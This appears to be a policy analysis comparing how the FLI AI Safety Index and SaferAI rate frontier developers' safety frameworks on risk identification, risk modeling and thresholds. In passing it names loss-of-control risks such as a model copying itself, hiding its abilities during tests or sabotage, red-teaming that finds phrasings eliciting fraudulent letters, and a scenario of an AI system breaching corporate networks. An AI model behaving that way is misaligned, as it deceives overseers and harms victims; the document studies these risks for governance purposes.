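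Safety Frameworks has four indicators, which match SaferAI's four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Risk modeling falls under risk identification, which the Future of Life Institute defines as covering known risks from the literature, open-ended red teaming to find new ones, and other techniques, "including threat modeling when appropriate, to develop a deep understanding of possible risk scenarios".

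The phrase "when appropriate" makes this standard looser than SaferAI's, which requires a risk model for every domain a company covers. The definition also leaves out publication and outside review of the risk models, which together account for about half of SaferAI's risk modeling score.

FLI assesses thresholds under the Risk Analysis and Evaluation indicator, where it considers whether a company has turned its risk tolerance into measurable limits and tied each limit to a safeguard. The indicator's definition doesn't mention risk models, so a company could present a set of thresholds and safeguards without explaining where the thresholds came from.

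FLI gave the panel a description of each grade in both domains. In shortened form:

| Grade | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| A | State-of-the-art tests, valid, reproducible and independently reviewed; no potential for serious harm | Comprehensive; clear on risk identification, risk modeling, thresholds, safeguards and governance |
| B | Robust tests with limited outside review; serious harms well controlled | Covers the key risks with defined thresholds and oversight; minor gaps |
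| C | Partial tests of uneven quality, little outside input; serious harms mostly controlled | Outlines risks and safeguards, but thresholds or governance lack detail |
| D | Fragmented, weak tests, no outside review; serious harms poorly controlled | Vague on risks and safeguards; poorly defined governance |
| F | No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled | No credible framework |

Risk modeling appears only in the description of an A grade in Safety Frameworks. A panelist who followed the scale strictly could give a B to a company that covers the main risks, sets thresholds and has oversight, even if it has never written down a risk scenario.

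The scale for Risk Assessment doesn't mention risk models. The closest concept is validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A strict panelist could decide that a test has little validity unless the company can say which step of which scenario it represents. That would be a good reason to mark down an unexplained benchmark, but FLI leaves panelists to think of it themselves.

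The panel also departed from the scales. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, which should mean an F for all four. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. A developer can therefore get a D- in this domain without a framework or a published risk model.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Overall |
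|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F (0.33) |

### From SaferAI's percentages to descriptions

FLI used to present the evidence differently. *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024), the press release for the first edition, already lists Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks as separate categories. Seven panelists graded six companies in December 2024, and four of those panelists (Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell) were still on the panel in 2026.

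That edition had 42 indicators, five more than in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, some companies had made a serious effort to assess their risks or had written a first framework, while others had not taken even basic precautions. The panel called for third parties to validate every company's risk assessments. Russell said that none of the companies' safety work offered a quantitative guarantee, and he doubted that the current way of building AI could ever provide one. A company would need something like a quantitative risk model to attempt such a guarantee.

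By July 2025, Safety Frameworks had its current four indicators, and the evidence for them consisted of percentages. The Future of Life Institute's sheet for Risk Identification that month, the source of the Meta and OpenAI figures worked through earlier, lists twelve criteria with their weights and scores for five companies. Panelists could see that Meta scored 69% for risk modeling, Anthropic 41%, OpenAI 36%, Google DeepMind 25% and xAI 1%. They still chose the letter grades, but the evidence they were given included SaferAI's judgments about which criteria matter and which companies meet them well.

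In the December 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute kept SaferAI's three headings (known risks, unknown risks and risk modeling) but replaced the scores with descriptions. Under risk modeling, for example, it described how OpenAI defines a threat model and who approves it, and noted that OpenAI's framework contains no specific methods, list of risk scenarios or complete risk models. Panelists had to decide for themselves how much those omissions mattered.

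The July 2026 sheet has the same headings and again no scores, although FLI still drew on SaferAI's evidence.

The change to descriptions lets the panel disagree with SaferAI about how good a framework is, although the panel still looks at the framework through SaferAI's categories. A panelist who sees "69%" next to "36%" will find it hard to form a separate opinion, and FLI's grade would add nothing if the panel simply converted SaferAI's percentages into letters.

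The drawback is that grades can now depend heavily on which facts FLI's staff put into a short paragraph. The December 2025 and July 2026 editions both covered the same version of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025. In the later edition, FLI's staff still noted that the framework specifies no methods for threat modeling, but they dropped the remark about missing scenarios and risk models, even though OpenAI hadn't added either. A panelist who relied on the newer sheet would know less about what OpenAI had left out, and might give it a higher grade for that reason alone.

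A percentage can also be wrong, but a scorer with a fixed list of criteria has to answer the same question about publication for every company in every edition. A scorer writing a free description can easily skip that question.

### How much can a risk model count?

FLI doesn't say how much risk modeling contributes to a company's grade, and it can't, because the panelists choose their own weights. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose that every panelist treated all parts as equal. Risk modeling is one of three parts of Risk Identification, which is one of four indicators in Safety Frameworks, which is one of six domains:

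1/3 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/72 ≈ 1.4%

This is only an illustration, and the panelists may have graded differently. SaferAI's risk modeling criteria make up 10% of its overall score. Most of the difference arises because FLI's index covers more topics. Within Safety Frameworks alone, risk modeling would count for one twelfth, or about 8%, close to SaferAI's figure.

Under the same assumption, a company that went from an F to an A on risk modeling and changed nothing else would gain a third of a point in Safety Frameworks, which is about one step, such as from a C to a C+. Its overall score would rise by less than 0.06. That would change its overall letter grade only if the company were just below a boundary, as OpenAI is with 2.28.

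The true influence of risk models could be larger. A panelist who thinks everything else in a framework depends on good risk models may give them a lot of weight, and they may also affect the Risk Assessment grade if the panelist looks for them there. Their influence could also be zero for a panelist who cares mainly about who has the authority to stop a release. FLI collects only one grade per domain from each panelist and doesn't publish those individual grades, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

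The letter grade alone doesn't show how reviewers judged a company's risk models. They credited Meta with "strong threat modeling" but still gave it a C- for Safety Frameworks. They objected that Meta dealt inadequately with chemical and biological risks, left thresholds undisclosed and gave its board no power over releases.

The grading sheets are therefore better evidence of whether developers use risk models than the grades are. They describe each company's risk modeling in a paragraph with page references, so readers can check the description against the company's policy.

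### Can a campaigning organization grade fairly?

FLI also campaigns on AI policy. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it organized the Superintelligence Statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and controllable. This raises the objection that FLI may grade companies by how far they agree with it.

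One of the ten indicators in Information Sharing is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, and another is whether it filled in FLI's survey. If all indicators within a domain counted equally, each of these two would make up one tenth of one of six domains, or about 1.7% of the total. Endorsing the statement, which FLI organized, would then count for slightly more than all of a company's risk modeling.

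The survey indicator is easier to defend than the one for endorsing the statement, since companies that answer the survey reveal things they haven't published elsewhere. Endorsing the statement is a political position, and a company could reject it while managing its risks well.

FLI's aims also show in its first recommendation to Anthropic, which is to restore the company's earlier commitment to pause. Many people who don't share FLI's wider views would consider this sensible, because a safety framework means less if a company can drop its central promise. Still, it is hard to tell how much the recommendation comes from FLI's assessment and how much from its campaigning.

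FLI's main safeguard is that a panel, rather than its own staff, assigns the grades. FLI says it picked panelists who had relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and in 2024 it favored academics over people from industry to avoid such conflicts. This protects against commercial bias but not against the panelists sharing an outlook. Krueger, a panelist who founded an organization called Evitable and initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment FLI published with the 2026 results. FLI chose both the panelists and the indicators, and a panel less worried about extreme risks might have graded every company more generously.

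A generally severe panel would lower all the grades but not necessarily change their order, so the ranking is somewhat more trustworthy than the letter grades. The indicator for whether a company's leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk is an exception, because it favors companies that share FLI's concerns over those that don't. That indicator and the two on the statement and the survey all belong to Information Sharing, so they shouldn't affect the grades in Risk Assessment or Safety Frameworks.

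FLI also publishes its evidence. A company that suspects bias can compare its entry in the grading sheet with its own documents and point out what FLI got wrong or omitted. But it can't check how the evidence led to the grade, because it doesn't know who gave which grade or what weights they used.

Mistral, which came last, objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that FLI's approach penalizes open-source efforts such as its own, where customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to build in. One FLI indicator does favor companies that keep users from removing a model's safeguards, which is hard to do once anyone can download the model. But another indicator, on privacy, counts downloadable models in a company's favor.

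Mistral got an F in Safety Frameworks because it has published no framework, not because of those two indicators, which belong to Current Harms. Meta has also released many models for download, but it has published a framework that includes rules for open releases. An open developer arguably needs a risk model more than a closed one does, because it can't take a model back once people have copied it.

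The charge of advocacy is weakest for risk models. FLI took the structure of the Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, which had based it on risk management in older industries. A company also doesn't have to agree with FLI about superintelligence to write down how its model could help someone carry out an attack.

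## Do developers explain which risks they cover and search for unknown ones?

A developer has to decide which risks to cover before it can model them. Most companies cover much the same short list but explain little about how they chose it, and hardly any have promised to look for other risks. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published safety frameworks a median score of 16% for risk identification. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, and the peer ceiling was 47%.

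### The scores

The three columns on the right cover the choice of risks and make up 60% of the dimension. Risk modeling makes up the rest.

| Company | Risk identification | Known risks: coverage | Known risks: justified omissions | Unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 23% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
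| xAI | 22% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Magic | 12% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 11% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 16% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 75% | 50% | 10% |

OpenAI leads because of its handling of known risks, which earned it 25 of its 32 points. Meta and xAI earned more than half of their points for risk modeling. Google DeepMind and xAI both scored 22%, but Google DeepMind earned most of its score for a broad list of risks, so the total is a poor guide to how a company chose which risks to cover.

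Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, so their scores apply to earlier versions. The OpenAI and xAI frameworks that SaferAI scored were still current in June 2026.

### Similar lists, few reasons

Nine of the twelve companies track two to four of these broad areas of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over AI systems. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. OpenAI covers fewer areas but gets the same 75% for coverage, largely because it splits loss of control into more specific dangers, such as a model copying itself to other computers or hiding its abilities during tests.

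The lists may be alike because every company studied the evidence and reached the same conclusion, because companies copied one another, or because they listed the dangers that governments ask about. Outsiders could tell which explanation is right only if companies gave their reasons, and SaferAI found few reasons. Five companies scored zero for justifying what they leave out, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 scored more than 10%.

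Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, at least states openly that it excludes some risks, namely radiological and nuclear weapons and models that act autonomously or replicate themselves. It argues that studies of how likely these abilities are to arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack clear threat models. SaferAI gave this a score of 10%.

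Cohere deserves some credit for stating a reason, since readers can then argue with it. But the reason shows only that nobody knows how large the risk is, which isn't the strong justification SaferAI asks for. If nobody has a good threat model of self-replication, a developer could just as well conclude that it should commission one. Cohere would have a better case if it argued from its own models. A company can test whether its model can copy itself and publish the result, even if the wider research is immature.

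Anthropic made almost the same argument as Cohere in the version SaferAI scored. The Future of Life Institute recorded in December 2025 that Anthropic left out highly persuasive models because, after consulting experts, it judged this ability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". SaferAI gave Anthropic 25%. Anthropic's reason for the omission is no stronger than Cohere's, but Anthropic also described the sources of its priorities, which Cohere's stated reason does not. These sources included commissioned reports, forecasters and talks with other companies.

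OpenAI instead applies general rules. It puts a risk on its main list, the Tracked Categories, only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (more than people could already do without AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It assigns some other risks to Research Categories for further work. SaferAI gave OpenAI 50%, the best score of the twelve. Stelling and colleagues object that OpenAI doesn't explain which rule each excluded risk fails.

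Nuclear and radiological weapons show why the explanation matters. OpenAI has made them a Research Category, so it presumably thinks they fail at least one rule. A nuclear explosion is clearly severe and instantaneous, so OpenAI may think that an AI system is unlikely to help anyone build such a weapon, that nobody can measure the help, or that the help would add nothing to what people can already do. The right response depends on the reason. OpenAI should work on measuring the risk if nobody can measure it, but can ignore an implausible risk until its models change.

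Meta has similar rules but got only 10%. One likely reason is that OpenAI also names risks it has set aside.

Rules like these also leave a company a lot of room in how it describes a harm, and the description can determine whether the risk counts. Meta defines a net-new outcome as one that people can't currently bring about, as described, without general-purpose AI. The fraud gang from the earlier example shows the problem, if we ignore that $4 million is far too little to count as catastrophic. If Meta described the outcome as criminals tricking a company into paying the wrong account, it wouldn't be new, because criminals already do this by hand. If Meta described it as five people stealing $4 million a year this way, it would be new, because five people can't write that many letters without AI. In 2026 one of FLI's reviewers complained that Meta's framework "narrows what counts as in-scope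 risk".

### What the lists contained in 2026

By June 2026 some of the lists had grown. The table compares the five companies in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index that have a framework, using evidence FLI gathered for the July 2026 edition.

| Document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | CBRN | No | Sabotage by the model; automated research | No |
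| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | CBRN | Yes | Sabotage and loss of control | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological for research only | Yes | AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy for research only | No |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research; misalignment | Yes |
| Meta | Chemical and biological; radiological and nuclear as emerging areas | Yes | Yes, since April 2026 | No |
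| xAI | Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Only as a tendency to deceive users |

Anthropic wrote a framework for legal compliance that is separate from its scaling policy. Each document covers risks that the other leaves out, partly because they set different thresholds for harm. The compliance framework covers harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, figures that closely follow California's act. The scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" for something much worse, such as a threat to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. A large cyberattack could meet the compliance framework's threshold but not the scaling policy's.

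This is a sensible way to sort risks, but Anthropic would still need to explain why no cyberattack could destabilize global systems. In 2025 its scaling policy at least listed cyber operations as an emerging category under evaluation. Omitting them is harder to accept in 2026 because, as the Future of Life Institute reports, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance.

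The compliance framework covers the same four risks that the European code of practice requires companies always to consider. Anthropic considered persuasion too poorly understood to include in May 2025, but by March 2026 it was back as harmful manipulation. The code seems a simpler explanation for its return than scientific progress, though both are possible. A company that takes its list from the law may well cover more risks than it would have chosen on its own, but it still hasn't explained how it would notice a risk that lawmakers missed.

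Google DeepMind now explains its choice of risks a little better. In version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, it attributed the choice to "early research" on which areas were most likely to lead to severe harm. It treated misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as exploratory. In version 3.1, it includes misalignment in one of its two main groups of risks. It also says it draws on its models' capabilities and tendencies, its internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research. But it still doesn't explain why it included manipulation and left out, say, large-scale fraud.

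Meta made a bigger change in April 2026, when it added loss of control to a framework that in 2025 had covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It described two outcomes in which a critical control mechanism fails, and it calls loss of control a nascent field that needs continuous research. Cohere had given much the same reason for leaving out autonomy risks, so Meta's framework is decent evidence that a company can cover a poorly understood risk and be open about how little it knows.

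xAI has only two headings, malicious use and loss of control. Almost any danger would fit under one of them, which makes the list look more complete than it is. For malicious use, xAI focuses on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It describes no formal process for identifying risks.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no framework of their own, so FLI's staff recorded shared commitments that these companies had signed. The three Chinese companies signed a set from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. They committed to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields" and to test models in areas such as healthcare, finance and law. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments. Readers can't learn from these commitments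 which risks a particular company takes seriously, and one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". To make their own lists of risks, the Chinese companies could draw on a voluntary Chinese standard on risk management, which already includes weapons development and loss of control among the sources of risk.

OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for choosing risks, and Google DeepMind describes its sources, so the FLI panelist who found "no discussion of how risks are chosen" overstated the problem, taken literally. But none of the five developers seems to start from a long list of candidate risks and give a reason for each one it removes, which outsiders would need to check the choice.

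The same panelist called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The panelist may have meant cases like those in the lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves. A threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident excludes people who die one at a time, however many there are. Companies may deal with such cases under other policies, and a framework for catastrophes has to exclude some harms, but companies could still explain why theirs cover only sudden, large events.

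### Searching for risks nobody has listed

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for unknown risks. G42 and NVIDIA scored 7%, and Amazon scored 10%. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks".

The sub-criteria in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) are detailed enough to show what kind of commitment would score well. For example, a company could promise that before every major release, eight testers who had no part in writing its list of risks would spend four weeks using the model to look for ways of causing severe harm that aren't on the list. The testers would include a biologist, a security engineer and a fraud investigator, and they would use a version that doesn't refuse requests and has all the tools the company plans to offer. An outside team would do the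 same on the same terms. The company would also have to explain why eight people and four weeks are enough, which may be the hardest part because nobody knows how long it takes to find an unknown risk.

The testers' goal matters more than their number. Stelling and colleagues count red teaming as open-ended only if it aims to discover unknown risks or pathways to harm. In the fraud example, a tester might find a phrasing that gets the AI system to write fraudulent letters, which is a new weakness in the safeguards against a known risk. Another tester might notice that the system can also open bank accounts. That changes the risk model, because the gang is no longer limited to 100 payments a year.

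OpenAI deserves its zero under this definition. It describes red teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), but uses them to find "unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats" across its corporate, research and product systems, which sounds mostly like a security program. The testers might come across a new kind of harm, but OpenAI doesn't ask them to look for one.

Anthropic's zero also seems fair, and its newer documents would probably not change it. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither specifies a search for new risk domains before release. Anthropic relies on literature reviews, experts, its own research, and what it learns from monitoring released models and investigating incidents. Monitoring helps because users will try things that no small team of testers would think of, but it reveals a risk only after the company has exposed people to it, which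 is too late if the harm is irreversible.

The zero for Google DeepMind is harder to defend. In version 3.0, which SaferAI scored, Google DeepMind wrote that it would "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains where severe risks may arise". It gave no method, staff or schedule, but stating the aim should have earned it the 10% for a bare mention. NVIDIA scored higher for writing only that it "may" test for emerging risks.

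Meta has an even better case for credit. The Future of Life Institute wrote in December 2025 that Meta's process included workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and new tests if they found any. In their discussion section, Stelling and colleagues single out Meta as the only company that commits to scanning for new risks after release or feeding them back into its risk models. Yet they gave it zero, and their results section says that no company offers an alternative process for finding new risks. They may have reasoned that workshops don't count because the criterion is about red teaming, in which people probe an actual model.

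That difference is real, but Meta's process had another weakness. According to FLI's later account, Meta begins the exercise once it finds that a model is likely to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, which is an odd time to start looking for risks outside the list. Meta now also commits to modeling threats in advance, to help determine whether models with new capabilities may pose novel risks. Red teamers can discover that a model does something nobody expected, while experts in a workshop can think of a path to harm that takes months and would never show up in a four-week test.

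Partial credit would therefore have been fairer. If SaferAI had given Meta 25% for its internal search and nothing for outside testing, Meta's risk identification score would have risen by 3.5 points, to about the level of Anthropic's. Giving Google DeepMind 10% would have added at most two points to its score. Even then, no company would have reached 20% for unknown risks, so SaferAI's main finding would still hold.

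Companies can commit to searching for unknown risks, as OpenAI once did. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it promised a "dedicated workstream" for identifying and adding new categories of risk, and it acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues also point to published methods, including Anthropic's red-teaming research from 2022 and a review by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of risk assessment techniques from other industries. The European code now calls for open-ended testing too, to identify unexpected behaviors and emergent properties. Companies that follow the code will have to do some of this work even if they never promise it in a public framework.

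## Do developers publish risk models and derive tests and thresholds from them?

Only two of the twelve companies published anything close to a risk model in the frameworks that SaferAI scored, and none showed that it derived its thresholds from one. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 41% for risk modeling and xAI 31%. The other ten scored between 4% and 29%.

### What earned the scores

In version 1.1 of its framework, which SaferAI scored, Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes. It then describes threat scenarios (its term for risk scenarios) that could lead to each outcome and gives examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need.

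In the first cyber outcome, an attacker breaks into the network of a large company that follows the best security practices, such as installing every update and requiring a second proof of identity at login. In the matching scenario, the AI system enters the network by itself, gains wider access, moves from machine to machine, finds the valuable data and copies it out, so that the attacker can demand a ransom or keep the company's secrets. It does this either quickly or for much less than such services cost on the black market. The enabling capability is professional-level skill at complex capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a participant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

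Readers can dispute this scenario. For example, a security expert might object that professionals who do well at capture-the-flag exercises still fail against a network that people are monitoring, so the capability Meta lists isn't enough. But Meta doesn't estimate how many attackers would try, how often they would succeed or what a break-in would cost the victim, so nobody could calculate a threshold from the scenario. The fraud example would have the same gap if it described the letters to the accounts clerk but left out the 1,000 correspondences, the 2% success rate and the $40,000 payments.

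xAI covers less ground in more detail. For biological and chemical weapons, it lists five critical steps at which its models should refuse to give detailed information or substantial help. According to the Future of Life Institute, it worked these out with experts from organizations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the think tank RAND. Stelling and colleagues call the list the leading practice in the industry and the only risk model that any company has published in a framework.

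xAI can test its models and block misuse at each of the five steps on its list. But it doesn't combine the steps into scenarios, so readers can't tell whether a person who gets help with one step could manage the other four alone. That would depend on the person, since a trained chemist and a beginner would get stuck at different steps. xAI also has no such list for cyberattacks or loss of control, which is probably why it scored below Meta even though SaferAI considers xAI's list the only real risk model.

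The 29% score must be Anthropic's, since no other company's overall score for risk identification is high enough to allow it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to mapping actors, attack pathways and harms, and to making "a compelling case" that it had found the most likely and consequential ones, but it listed no scenarios. SaferAI gave Anthropic credit for outside validation because the company expected auditors to check its threat modeling, but those checks would cover only the security of its models against theft. Anthropic may have started there because security auditing is an established profession. Outside experts could also review its account of how a model might help with a biological weapon, which matters more for deciding what to test.

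Cohere and NVIDIA rate harms without modeling how those harms would happen. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability. Either method can help a company decide which risks to work on first. But a company that rated payment fraud "high likelihood, medium severity" still wouldn't know which step slows a gang down, such as writing letters, so it wouldn't know what to test.

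SaferAI gave Cohere 75% for prioritizing severe and probable risks, the highest score among the twelve developers. The criterion has a small weight, so this adds only 4.5 points to Cohere's risk modeling score. That score works out at 7 or 8%, so Cohere earned more than half of it without a risk model.

No company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none commits to updating those models with what its red teams find. Every company scored 10% or less on updating. This omission is harder to excuse because fixing it requires no new science, only telling the people who maintain the risk model what the testers found.

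### From risk models to thresholds

A company could publish excellent risk scenarios without using them to set its thresholds. SaferAI has a criterion for whether risk modeling justifies a company's thresholds and safeguards. Google DeepMind scored 50% on it, OpenAI and Meta each scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

In the table, the figures marked "about" follow from each company's score for risk identification as a whole.

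| Company | Risk modeling | Thresholds and safeguards justified by risk modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 25% |
| xAI | 31% | 10% or less |
| Anthropic | 29% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | about 18% | 25% |
| G42 | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | about 13% | 50% |

Google DeepMind ranks last among these six companies for risk modeling but first for using it, so a company's score for publishing risk models is a poor guide to whether it acts on them.

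Google DeepMind leads because of its reasoning about model theft. It assigns each capability threshold a security level from RAND's scale and explains the choice. For example, it argues that models that could speed up AI research need much stronger security because a thief could use them to build still more powerful models, with lasting effects on society.

That argument does connect a path to harm with a safeguard, but 50% looks generous. It explains why the model needs protection once it reaches the threshold, but not why the threshold is where it is. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind only 10% for defining its risk tolerance, because the company refers to "severe harm" without defining it. A company can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable unless it has said how much risk it accepts.

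OpenAI has a sensible procedure for safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the company maps the paths to harm under the planned release, picks safeguards for them, and decides how to measure the safeguards' effectiveness and how effective they must be. But FLI's staff found no clear mapping between OpenAI's thresholds and its tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic (in version 2.2) also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk. This is a claim about a risk model, and a company would need to work through the scenarios to find out whether it is true. For example, if five fraud gangs already have a good letter-writing system, a second system helps them less than the first did, but it might also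 help a sixth gang that couldn't get the first one.

xAI has the opposite problem from Google DeepMind. It sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, which few companies do. It measures the first with its own set of biology and chemistry questions, developed with SecureBio. But FLI found that xAI ties these numbers to no particular threat scenario and specifies no safeguards that they would trigger. Readers get a list of critical steps and a numerical limit, without an explanation of how many wrong answers it would take to help someone through a step.

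Most other companies avoid numerical thresholds. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, typically because they use terms like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement is an exception. A model reaches this threshold if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI could check this, but it would still need a risk model to explain why the danger begins at five times the old speed and not at two or ten.

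### Tests without a stated reason

The same gap appears in the tests companies have run. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) suggested that Anthropic explain "why/how exactly" a particular evaluation relates to a class of risks. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the index, so the explanation was probably missing at lower-graded companies too. A year later, the institute recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

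The July 2026 panel was more positive about threat modeling itself. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, partly because of its threat modeling. They called Meta's threat modeling strong and found "some useful threat modeling" at xAI, but criticized xAI for not giving anyone defined authority to act when a threshold is breached.

The two companies with the best published risk models, by SaferAI's count, got the worst Risk Assessment grades, which cover actual testing, among the five that have a framework. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while the other three each got a C+. Meta had run more evaluations than before but none on manipulation, which its framework doesn't cover either. xAI had published no data on AI research abilities, which a reviewer called one of several "gaping holes" in its testing.

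The most telling gap is that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that FLI assessed. These trials measure how much more a person can do with the AI system than without it, and many misuse scenarios, like the fraud example, depend on that difference. Trials are slow and expensive, and a company may reasonably skip one for a model that fails much easier tests. But a company that skips the trial for a strong model has to estimate the most important number in its scenario some other way.

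### What the 2026 revisions changed

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all rewritten the relevant parts of their frameworks since SaferAI scored them.

Under version 3 of its policy, **Anthropic** moved its threat models into a new kind of document, a risk report that it publishes every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report must include threat modeling, which Anthropic defines as "the specific ways that models might pose threats", and explain how the company decided whether to continue developing and deploying its systems given the risks. Outsiders review some of these reports.

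This is an improvement because Anthropic now has to publish its threat models and connect them to a decision. It could also update the reports as models change every few months, which it can't easily do with a framework. In its later ratings, SaferAI can give credit for the commitment to publish such reports, but not for their contents.

But the link between thresholds and safeguards loosened. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set capability levels and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level to keep risk acceptable. The new policy has a table of capability thresholds and the safeguards they call for, but Anthropic describes the table as what the whole industry would have to do. Anthropic lists its own, less ambitious plans separately. Its reason is that the overall risk depends on many developers, so no company can keep it low alone.

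One of the table's recommendations for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing an AI model. That argument would be very hard to make without a risk model, so this is a good standard, but Anthropic hasn't promised to meet it.

Justifying a threshold in advance is also different from justifying a decision in a report. Suppose the fraud developer first learns that operators with its AI system keep up five times as many conversations, and then announces that the danger begins at six times. The reasoning might be sound, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the result had influenced it. This is why SaferAI asks for justification in advance.

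**Google DeepMind** changed less. Version 3.0 already described risk modeling as analyzing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Version 3.1 states that the company derives its capability thresholds from this analysis, and that its early warning tests examine specific threats and scenarios identified through risk modeling. It also adds a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches one of the main thresholds, the company also prepares a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

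As described, this is the right chain of reasoning, from a path to harm to a threshold to a test. But according to FLI, Google DeepMind still doesn't specify its risk modeling method, so outsiders can't check whether the thresholds came from the analysis.

Meta made the most useful changes. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists eight catastrophic outcomes and twelve threat scenarios. Meta published the framework in April 2026 with a safety report on its model Muse Spark, as announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

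In Meta's first cyber scenario, the AI system now only has to contribute substantially to the attack instead of carrying it out alone, and the victim's defenses are typical for its kind instead of the best available. Both changes make it easier for a model to qualify as dangerous. However, the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also lists four enabling capabilities instead of one. They include writing personalized phishing messages at scale and mapping a complex network faster than an expert.

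Meta then describes its tests for the scenario, which begin with simple challenges that involve a single target and few defenses. If a model scores below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the model poses no more than moderate risk. The score is the chance that the model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If all challenges were equally hard, a model that solved each one with a probability of about 13% per attempt would score 75%, since 1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75, and would move on to the next stage.

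At that stage, Meta provisionally rates the model as high risk and gives it harder tests. For the first scenario, the model has to break into a simulated corporate network with several machines and standard defenses. If it completes even one attack from start to finish without setting off an alarm, it reaches Meta's example threshold for "high" risk, and Meta can't release it without safeguards that bring the risk back down.

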